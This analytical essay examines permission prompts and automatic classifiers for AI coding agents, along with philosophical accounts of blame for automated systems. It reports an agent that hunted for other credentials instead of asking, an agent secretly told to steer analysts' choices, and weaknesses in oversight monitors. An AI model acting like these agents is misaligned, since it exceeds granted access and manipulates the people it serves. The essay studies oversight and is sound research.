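A high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading, because if 97 requests in 100 are harmless, a careful user will approve 97. The comparison with plans is also imperfect. Someone may reject a plan just to get a simpler one, but they seldom have any reason to refuse a command that lists files. Plans also give people more to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, finds that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which is the least informative format.

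Users' settings are better evidence that they find the prompts a burden. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users have at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for typed commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off. The company blames approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as they approve many requests that are nearly all harmless. This resembles the cry-wolf effect, except that people get used to approving requests rather than ignoring alarms.

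In independent surveys, many people also admit to reading permission prompts carelessly. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skimmed them and 21 per cent said they approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something every 10 seconds. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a much smaller study, only 3 of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them.

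### The test with 1,053 paid testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work on code in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. The company then ran the same commands past its classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow or block an action. From the totals that Anthropic gives, the results were:

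| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89 per cent. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring both checks would have raised the share stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

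Testers stopped the dangerous command about 17 per cent of the time when they saw it early in a session, and about 5 per cent of the time after 50 or more prompts. The drop suggests fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when testers saw the command. If it didn't, some of the drop may reflect differences between testers, since those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

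Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify a change it wanted to make. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to worry about a deleted file. But they knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands each side refused in this test, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent.

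Correcting for all this probably wouldn't eliminate a gap of 75 percentage points. But 13.6 per cent is not a reliable estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands on their own machines. Even the fresh testers missed about five in six of them, so tiredness can't be the whole explanation.

### Prompts that show more

Part of the problem may be that the prompt leaves out information the user needs to judge the request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file called report.csv and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and file name both look fine, but the request doesn't show what the file contains.

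Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe, with one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
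| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

More information helped a good deal. Organising it around the consequence may have helped further, but the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance.

These volunteers refused 45 per cent of unsafe requests even with the barest prompt, far more than Anthropic's testers did. The studies differ in many ways, but the share of requests that were unsafe probably matters. Someone who finds that half the requests are unsafe has good reason to read the next one, but a developer may see hundreds of harmless prompts in a row. Reading 100 of them at 33 seconds each would take 55 minutes.

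In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned tasks. People who had to approve or block each action blocked 60 per cent of the overreach. For a second group, an automatic reviewer allowed 8 harmless actions and referred the other 10, including all 7 cases of overreach, to the person. This group blocked only 54 per cent of the overreach.

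A third group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The group blocked only 40 per cent of the overreach. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, participants had clicked to approve 133. Yan recruited some of this group later than the others, so the assignment was not fully random.

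Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Most people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome. Still, the second group's result shows that even when an automatic reviewer picks out the right actions, designers can lose much of the benefit by asking a person whether to allow them.

### An automatic check in place of the prompt

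Auto mode, Anthropic's replacement for the prompts, normally blocks risky actions without asking the user. It doesn't check file reads or edits to files inside the project, because the user can review and undo the edits later. Most other actions go to the classifier, where a fast filter flags suspicious ones and a slower step reasons about those. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so these can't affect the decision, however persuasive they are.

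When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If there is no user to ask, the agent stops instead.

In Anthropic's March tests, the classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by staff members' agents and missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 actions are dangerous. Asking the user about every action would produce 100,000 prompts, 0.1 per cent of them about dangerous actions. At the March rates, the classifier would block about 83 dangerous actions and 400 harmless ones, so about 17 per cent of its blocks would be justified. The other 17 dangerous actions would go ahead without anyone being asked.

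In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, it might treat a general request to tidy up code as permission to overwrite the project's history, or one earlier approval as permission for a similar action. Salerno and colleagues likewise warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

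Cursor, which makes another coding tool, has a similar system. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) reports that Cursor's reviewer blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it checks, and that about 7 per cent of chats lead to at least one interruption. A user who gets so few prompts has more reason to read each one. But she may have been doing something else for an hour, and will then have to work out what the agent has been doing before she can judge its request.

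### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, and had an AI model judge how much harm each contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting data from a live database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

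These percentages don't measure how often harm occurs across all sessions, because the safety system may flag sessions at different rates in the two modes. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of which contained serious harm. If the system flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3 and 2.4 per cent even though the modes were equally safe. Users also chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The data came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use it.

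The comparison is therefore weak evidence that auto mode is safer. But it suggests that manual approval fails to prevent some serious harm, which is consistent with the experiment on the testers.

### Questions the agent chooses to ask

A coding agent can also stop because it needs something from the user. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, examined 500,000 completed turns in Claude Code, a turn being the stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping. The most common reasons for stopping were:

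| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. A permission prompt triggered by a rule doesn't adjust to difficulty this way. The agent's own questions are closer to Shaikh's escalation formula, under which a system asks for help when the estimated chance of success falls too low. Claude Code still asks the user these questions in auto mode.

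The reasons in the table are Claude's own classifications. Anthropic cautions that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. An agent's questions also offer little protection when it is wrong but confident. In another incident Anthropic describes, an agent lacked access to something it needed and began searching the computer for other credentials instead of asking. An agent's actions therefore still need a separate check.

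The way an agent presents a choice can also influence the answer. In an Anthropic experiment from October 2026, 50 analysts each made four choices with an AI agent that was secretly instructed to favour one of two reasonable options. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that they took the favoured option 86 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent expected without influence. Yet 52 per cent of those who answered a final questionnaire thought the recommendation mainly reflected their own judgement. UA.News' *Analysts chose AI’s position in 86% of cases* notes that the experiment covered a single task and that the researchers deliberately set up the agents to take sides. An ordinary agent may have weaker preferences, but it still shares in the decision when a user picks from its list.

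### Why experienced users approve more and interrupt more

New users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic explains that users who approve each step have little need to interrupt, while those who let the agent run step in when it goes wrong.

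This explanation is plausible, although experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. The interruptions don't show how often people catch dangerous actions. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing information or corrections, at 32 per cent, followed by the agent being slow or doing too much, at 17 per cent. Interrupting also requires somebody to be watching, and it is too late if a command has already deleted a database.

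Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but the independent studies also give reason to doubt that a prompt for every action protects people. The case for having people watch the agent and interrupt it instead is less well supported, because nobody has shown how many dangerous actions this stops.

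### What a click of approval proves

Suppose again that 100 of every 100,000 requested commands are dangerous. If users approve 97 per cent of the harmless ones and, like the testers, 86 per cent of the dangerous ones, about 89 of every 100,000 approved commands will be dangerous. Because the rate falls only from 100 to about 89, an approval is very weak evidence that somebody checked the command and found it safe.

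The user's approval is better evidence that she could have prevented the harm. The command would not have run if she had refused, and she had no deadline, unlike the pilots of the 737 MAX. She has causal responsibility in that sense, and she also has role responsibility if her job includes reviewing the agent's actions.

Whether she deserves blame depends largely on what she could learn from the prompt. She has a fair chance to refuse if it's clear that the agent will erase the customer database. But a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, and approving it authorises whatever code is in that file. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file damage by agents and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt had been uninformative, with some reports in both groups. Reports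 of damage can't show how often prompts work, but they do show that a user may never have consciously given a recorded approval, or may have been unable to understand what it allowed.

The number of prompts also affects who is responsible. A developer who clicks through one clear warning has been careless. If she does so after 200 harmless requests, she has still made a mistake, but the company that designed the prompts could predict that many users would make it. If the company then relied on her click to avoid responsibility, it would be using her as a moral crumple zone. She is still partly responsible, because she could have slowed down or limited the agent to an isolated copy of the project, where mistakes do little damage.

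### Who answers when the prompt is gone

In auto mode, the user usually doesn't approve each command. Her responsibility depends on what she asked for, what access she gave the agent, and whether she chose the mode. The classifier now makes decisions that she used to make, so its developer has more causal responsibility when a dangerous command gets through.

In the opinion piece *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, Vonk (2026), a practitioner, distinguishes choosing auto mode from getting it by default. When he had switched it on himself, he accepted that any failure "was on me". Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in auto mode, and newer versions of Claude Code start in it by default on every plan. Vonk points out that a default also applies to people who never thought about it.

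In its published guidance, Anthropic says that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk and recommends that users still review the agent's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to live systems. This advice gives users a duty in the ordinary sense, but it doesn't settle who would be liable in court. Users can follow the advice only if they recognise a high-stakes change and switch modes before the agent makes it.

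Anthropic's own experiment casts some doubt on the advice, because people at the start of a session missed about 83 per cent of clearly dangerous commands. Developers may well do better when reviewing a few important changes to their own systems than testers did with somebody else's code, but the experiment didn't test that.

An employer can make the choice for everyone, as Garner Health, an Anthropic customer, did when it set auto mode as the default for all 550 of its employees. If an employee gives the agent a vague instruction and the agent deletes shared work, she may deserve some of the blame. But Garner Health chose how much checking her agent would get, and Anthropic built the check that failed.

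## When it is fair to blame the person who was alerted

A person who received an alert may have had little chance of preventing the harm if the alert was unclear, came too late, or was the two-hundredth that day. They are still easy to blame, because the log shows when the system sent the alert and that nobody responded.

Blame usually requires knowledge and control. Matthias (2004) writes in *The responsibility gap* that people are responsible for an action only if they know the facts surrounding it and can freely choose among suitable alternatives. By this standard, a supervisor is responsible only if she knew or should have known that something was wrong, could have acted in time, and had a fair chance to do so. An alert's content affects what she knows, its timing affects what she can do, and the number of earlier false alerts affects whether her chance was fair.

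Suppose a guard has to call the fire brigade within two minutes of any alert on his panel. If the warehouse is burning but the panel shows "Fault 7", which his manual lists as a low battery, he doesn't know about the fire and has no reason to suspect it. If the panel shows "Fire, bay 3" twenty seconds before the roof falls in, he knows about the fire but can't save the building. It isn't fair to blame him for the loss in either case.

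Ignorance is a poor excuse if the guard caused it himself, for example by muting the panel so that he could sleep. Philosophers call this tracing, because it traces responsibility for the outcome back to an earlier free choice. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the example of a drunk driver who is too impaired to avoid a crash but chose to drink beforehand. Tracing can also clear a person, for example if someone else secretly drugged the driver's tea.

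### What earlier false alerts excuse

After a long run of false alerts, it is sometimes right to ignore the next one. The students in the simulated chemical plant whose alarms were mostly false earned the most by ignoring them, so they were right to do so and needed no excuse.

More often, ignoring the alert is still a mistake, though the false alerts make it easier to understand. If 2 per cent of the guard's alerts are true and a missed fire is 1,000 times as bad as a needless call, he should call every time. If he stops calling after 200 false alerts, he deserves some blame, but less than a guard who ignores the first alert in a year. His employer could have foreseen this and repaired the panel, so it shares the blame, as does a company that sends too many permission prompts.

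There can also be too many alerts for one person to answer. Suppose a nurse gets 300 alarms in a 12-hour shift and each takes three minutes to check. She can check at most 240, so at least 60 will go unanswered. If one of those 60 turns out to be a cardiac arrest, she could have answered that alarm, but since she could not have answered them all, it is unfair to blame her unless she chose badly which ones to leave.

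### When nobody seems to be a fair target

Some philosophers argue that nobody can fairly be blamed for certain machine actions. Matthias called this the responsibility gap. Normally, he argues, a person who starts a machine accepts responsibility for what it does, provided it works as the manufacturer specified. Someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

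This arrangement fails, in his view, when a machine keeps learning after it is sold. He imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that she misses an important meeting. The building's staff didn't choose that behaviour, and the manufacturer couldn't have predicted it. It also wasn't a defect in the usual sense, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

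A supervisor can't always close this gap. Matthias notes that supervision is impossible when the machine has better information than the person or works too fast to follow. Supervision may also defeat the machine's purpose. One of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a pathologist. The program would be unnecessary if an expert could check every diagnosis.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon did something that would normally be a war crime. He rules out the programmers because they built the weapon to make its own choices, the commanding officer because the officer can't control those choices, and the machine because nobody can meaningfully punish it. He also holds that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

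Critics reply that designers, employers and commanders remain answerable for their decisions, even if they could not foresee the particular failure. The lift's manufacturer knew that the system would make mistakes while it learned, even though it didn't know who would be left waiting or when, and it could have programmed the lift to limit every wait to, say, five minutes. An officer likewise chooses whether, where and when to send a weapon.

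Matthias anticipates part of this reply. He accepts that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. But he objects that a statistic, such as 97 per cent of lifts running close to their best, doesn't rule out errors and so doesn't settle who is responsible for a particular one. He is right about individual errors, but somebody still decided that the error rate was acceptable, and that decision can be reckless or careful.

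Sometimes harm will follow even though everyone decided carefully. In Matthias's example, a NASA technician steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the cost. The chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems don't necessarily create a responsibility gap and that a gap isn't necessarily a problem. That seems right for a lost vehicle, and for many injuries if an insurer pays the victim regardless of fault. It is much harder to accept for the killings that concern Sparrow, because compensation doesn't answer the complaint that somebody died unjustly and nobody is accountable.

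Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. This "blank check" responsibility, as they call it, would apply even if the agreement were the person's only link to the weapon's actions. A general who agreed to it would have a strong reason to be careful about deploying the weapon. But agreeing can't make her guilty of a choice she never made. She has committed to explain, resign or accept a penalty, which is closer to liability than to fault.

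The responsibility gap applies to few of the systems that alert a supervisor. Matthias's argument applies only to machines whose behaviour their makers could not have predicted, and the system that pushed down the nose of the 737 MAX did what Boeing designed it to do. More often, several people are to blame and it is hard to determine each person's share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes that responsibility becomes harder to assign as systems become more complex. It is then tempting to blame whoever was closest to the controls.

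### How operators become moral crumple zones

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that a human operator can absorb blame in a similar way, except that this protects the technology and its reputation. Its main evidence comes from a nuclear accident, an air crash, and press coverage of both.

On 28 March 1979, maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water drain away. The control room filled with alarms. No instrument directly showed the operators the water level in the reactor, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps that were supplying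 more, and over a third of the core melted.

Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission found wider problems in how the plant was designed and run, but also wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish agrees that the operators made matters worse, but objects that the emphasis on them obscured the roles of the people who had designed the control room and the managers who had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe the workers were trying to clear.

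Air France flight 447 fell into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the probes that measured its airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings stalled, when he should have pushed it down. Elish accepts that the crew had enough time to recover and should have known how.

But the stall warning made this harder. When the nose was extremely high, the computer rejected the sensor reading as invalid and the warning stopped. Lowering the nose was the correct action, but it made the reading valid again and brought the warning back. Airbus also knew that the probes could ice up and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish found that American news reports concentrated on the pilots. A typical report, from CNN, mentioned Airbus's knowledge of the icing problem only in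 its second half.

She traces part of the problem to regulation. In the United States, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the automation does. An autopilot meets its certification standard as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If it disconnects with that much notice and the aircraft crashes, the autopilot worked by that standard, so only the pilot can have failed. An alert can therefore shift blame to a person without giving them a realistic chance to prevent the harm.

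Elish also describes a case in which the press blamed the computer rather than its operators. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. It displayed an error message indicating that it had not delivered the dose, so the technicians gave it again. Elish points out that the technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain, and that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, the operators knew that something was wrong but lacked the information to fix it, and the press had to explain the accident within days.

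Elish's cases are a few well-known accidents chosen to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how often operators absorb too much blame. She also says her subject is public perception, mostly in the United States, and not legal liability. An MIT Technology Review article on her work distinguishes who deserves the blame from who gets it. Calling someone a moral crumple zone makes a claim about both, because it means the person gets more blame than they deserve. Anyone who uses the label therefore has to show how much blame the person deserved.

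### Meaningful human control

The idea of meaningful human control comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Campaigners and governments wanted to keep people in charge of decisions to use force, but had no detailed account of what that required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to supply one. They argue that putting a person "in the loop" isn't enough, because someone who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light goes on helps cause the outcome but has little of the kind of control that matters for blame.

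Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing. A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. They give the example of an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Tesla's early attention check likewise detected a hand on the wheel instead of attention.

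The tracing condition requires at least one person, among those who design or use the system, who meets two tests:

- She understands what the system can do and how it may affect the world, or is in a position to.
- She understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects.

The same person must both understand the system's limits and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commander's responsibility, and a commander who accepts that responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Each meets only one condition, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control even though everyone is competent and well-meaning. The crew of Lion Air flight 610 were in much the same position as the commander, because they were responsible for an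 aircraft with a system they had never heard of.

Supervisors also have a duty to check in advance whether a system will let them do their job. If a pilot could have found out beforehand that he couldn't override a collision avoidance system, but didn't check, he may be responsible for a later crash that he was powerless to prevent. Designers have a duty to make such checks possible. A guard whose panel has a test button should press it at the start of his shift, but if only the factory can test the panel, responsibility for an undetected fault lies with people further up the chain.

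This account is good for finding where control was missing but less useful for deciding how much blame anyone deserves. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open how reliably a system must respond to human reasons, which they say depends on the setting. A company can also easily meet their tracing condition without helping the supervisor. It needs only one senior engineer who understands the system and accepts responsibility for it, even if the person who receives the alerts understands very little. In that case, it is fairer to blame the engineer than the person who was alerted.

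### The argument from accepted roles

The best reason to blame a supervisor who failed to respond is that responding was her job. She applied for it, accepted the training and pay, and knew the system could fail, since that was why the job existed. Other people also relied on her. A company may have put an unfinished machine on a public road only because someone would be watching it, and the pedestrians there had no say in that decision.

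Boredom is a weak excuse on this view. A lifeguard rarely sees anyone drowning, but we still blame her if a child drowns while she reads a magazine. She knew when she took the job that it would be dull and that someone might need rescuing, and excusing her because she was bored would defeat the purpose of having a lifeguard.

Tracing blame back to an earlier choice answers the objection that the alert came too late. The alert in Uber's test car came too late for anyone to stop, but Vasquez had started streaming a television show before the car reached a public road. She made that choice under no time pressure, and it is why she needed an alert.

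Holding supervisors responsible also has a practical benefit. If they could always blame the machine, they would have less reason to pay attention, and further failures would be more likely.

### When accepting the role is not enough

Agreeing to do a task doesn't make a person able to do it. If a lifeguard signs a contract to watch the water for 12 hours without a break and a child drowns in the eleventh hour, the pool's managers deserve more of the blame than she does, because nobody could keep that promise. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly argue that designers should use psychological evidence to find out whether drivers are in practice able and motivated to do their part when the system requests it.

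One rough test is to ask how many competent, careful people would have responded in time in the same situation. If 95 of 100 would have, it is fair to ask the person who didn't to explain why, but we can infer little about her from the failure if only 40 would have. The test can be too lenient, because speeding, for example, is still a fault even though most drivers sometimes do it. It therefore works best when it compares her with people who were trying. Anthropic's paid testers missed most dangerous commands even at the start of a session, which suggests that a developer who misses one may have done no worse than most people would.

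People must also know about a risk to accept it, so a general acceptance of risk doesn't cover what an employer or manufacturer chooses to hide. The captain of flight 610 had accepted a pilot's general responsibility for his aircraft, which includes coping with surprises, but he could not accept or train for the specific risk of a system that nobody had told him about.

The job may change after a person has accepted it, as Vasquez's did when Uber removed the second operator from each test car. She could have objected or resigned, and by staying she in some sense accepted the new role. But an employee may accept a worse job because she needs the wages rather than because she thinks it is safe, and Uber was better placed than Vasquez to judge the effects of the change. These facts affect how much of the blame should go to her alone, though they don't excuse her for streaming the television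 show.

Finally, other people keep their own responsibilities when a supervisor accepts his. The guard's employer is still at fault for buying a defective panel, even though the guard promised to answer alerts. The employer's negligence doesn't make the guard less negligent if he was asleep, because moral blame doesn't have to add up to 100 per cent the way a jury's shares of fault do.

### How people assign blame in experiments

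How people actually judge is a separate question from what is fair. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues tested it with invented crashes. Participants in the United States read about a car with a main driver and a second driver whose job was to watch and correct the first. Either driver could be a human or a machine. A pedestrian died in every story, and participants rated each driver on 100-point scales.

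In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly took over and steered into the pedestrian. People put most of the blame on whoever made the error. In the first study, the mistaken driver scored about 64 points higher for blame than the other driver, and it made no clear difference whether the mistaken driver was human.

In other stories both drivers erred: the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second failed to step in. The human now scored higher than the machine, whichever of them had been driving:

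| Study | Participants | What they read | Extra points for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short descriptions | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short descriptions | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | A choice between killing one person and killing five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Realistic newspaper articles | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000 | Realistic newspaper articles | 2.6 |

The human scored higher than the machine in every study, but the size of the gap varied. The fifth study is the best guide to the American public because its sample was nationally representative. In that study, the machine scored about 66 and the human scored 2.6 points higher, a difference that was statistically significant but small in practice.

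Awad and colleagues conclude that the presence of a human who also errs reduces the blame on the machine. In their second study, a machine driving alone scored 75.6 when it failed to avoid the pedestrian. When it made the same error with a human as its backup, it scored 59.5, and as the backup to a human driver, it scored 48.5. The first three studies support the conclusion directly, but the last two can't because they had no car driven entirely by machines for comparison.

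The ratings don't prove that people judge wrongly. In the early studies, they combined moral blame with how far each driver had caused the death. A participant might also give a machine a lower score because they think machines can't really deserve blame. Awad and colleagues leave open whether people were blaming the machine morally or in the way one blames a forest fire for displacing residents.

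The drop from 75.6 to 59.5 is harder to defend. Participants rated each driver on a separate scale, so they could have given both the maximum rating, and the machine's error was the same with or without a human in the car. One could argue that a company that provides a human backup has taken more care than one that provides none, but only if the backup can realistically do the job, which is the point in dispute.

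Awad and colleagues worry that juries will be too lenient with carmakers when both driver and machine err, and they suggest that federal safety rules may be needed instead. The verdict against Tesla over the Key Largo crash partly fits their finding, since the jury assigned the driver twice as much fault as the company. But the jury also awarded heavy punitive damages against Tesla, which was not lenient. Jurors hear far more about a case than a short story contains, and a single trial can't settle whether they share the bias.

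These experiments varied who drove and who erred, but not whether or how early the car alerted the driver. Alerts could matter if blame depends on broken norms, as Meier and colleagues found, because an alert creates a clear norm that the driver should respond. People might therefore blame a driver more for failing to respond to an alert than for missing a hazard the car gave no alert about, even when the alert came too late to act on.

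An experiment could test whether people blame a driver for ignoring an alert that came too late to act on. Three groups would read about the same crash, with the driver alerted ten seconds before impact, half a second before, or not at all. A fair judge could blame her more in the first version, where she had time to act, but should blame her almost equally in the other two, because half a second is too short for almost any driver to brake.
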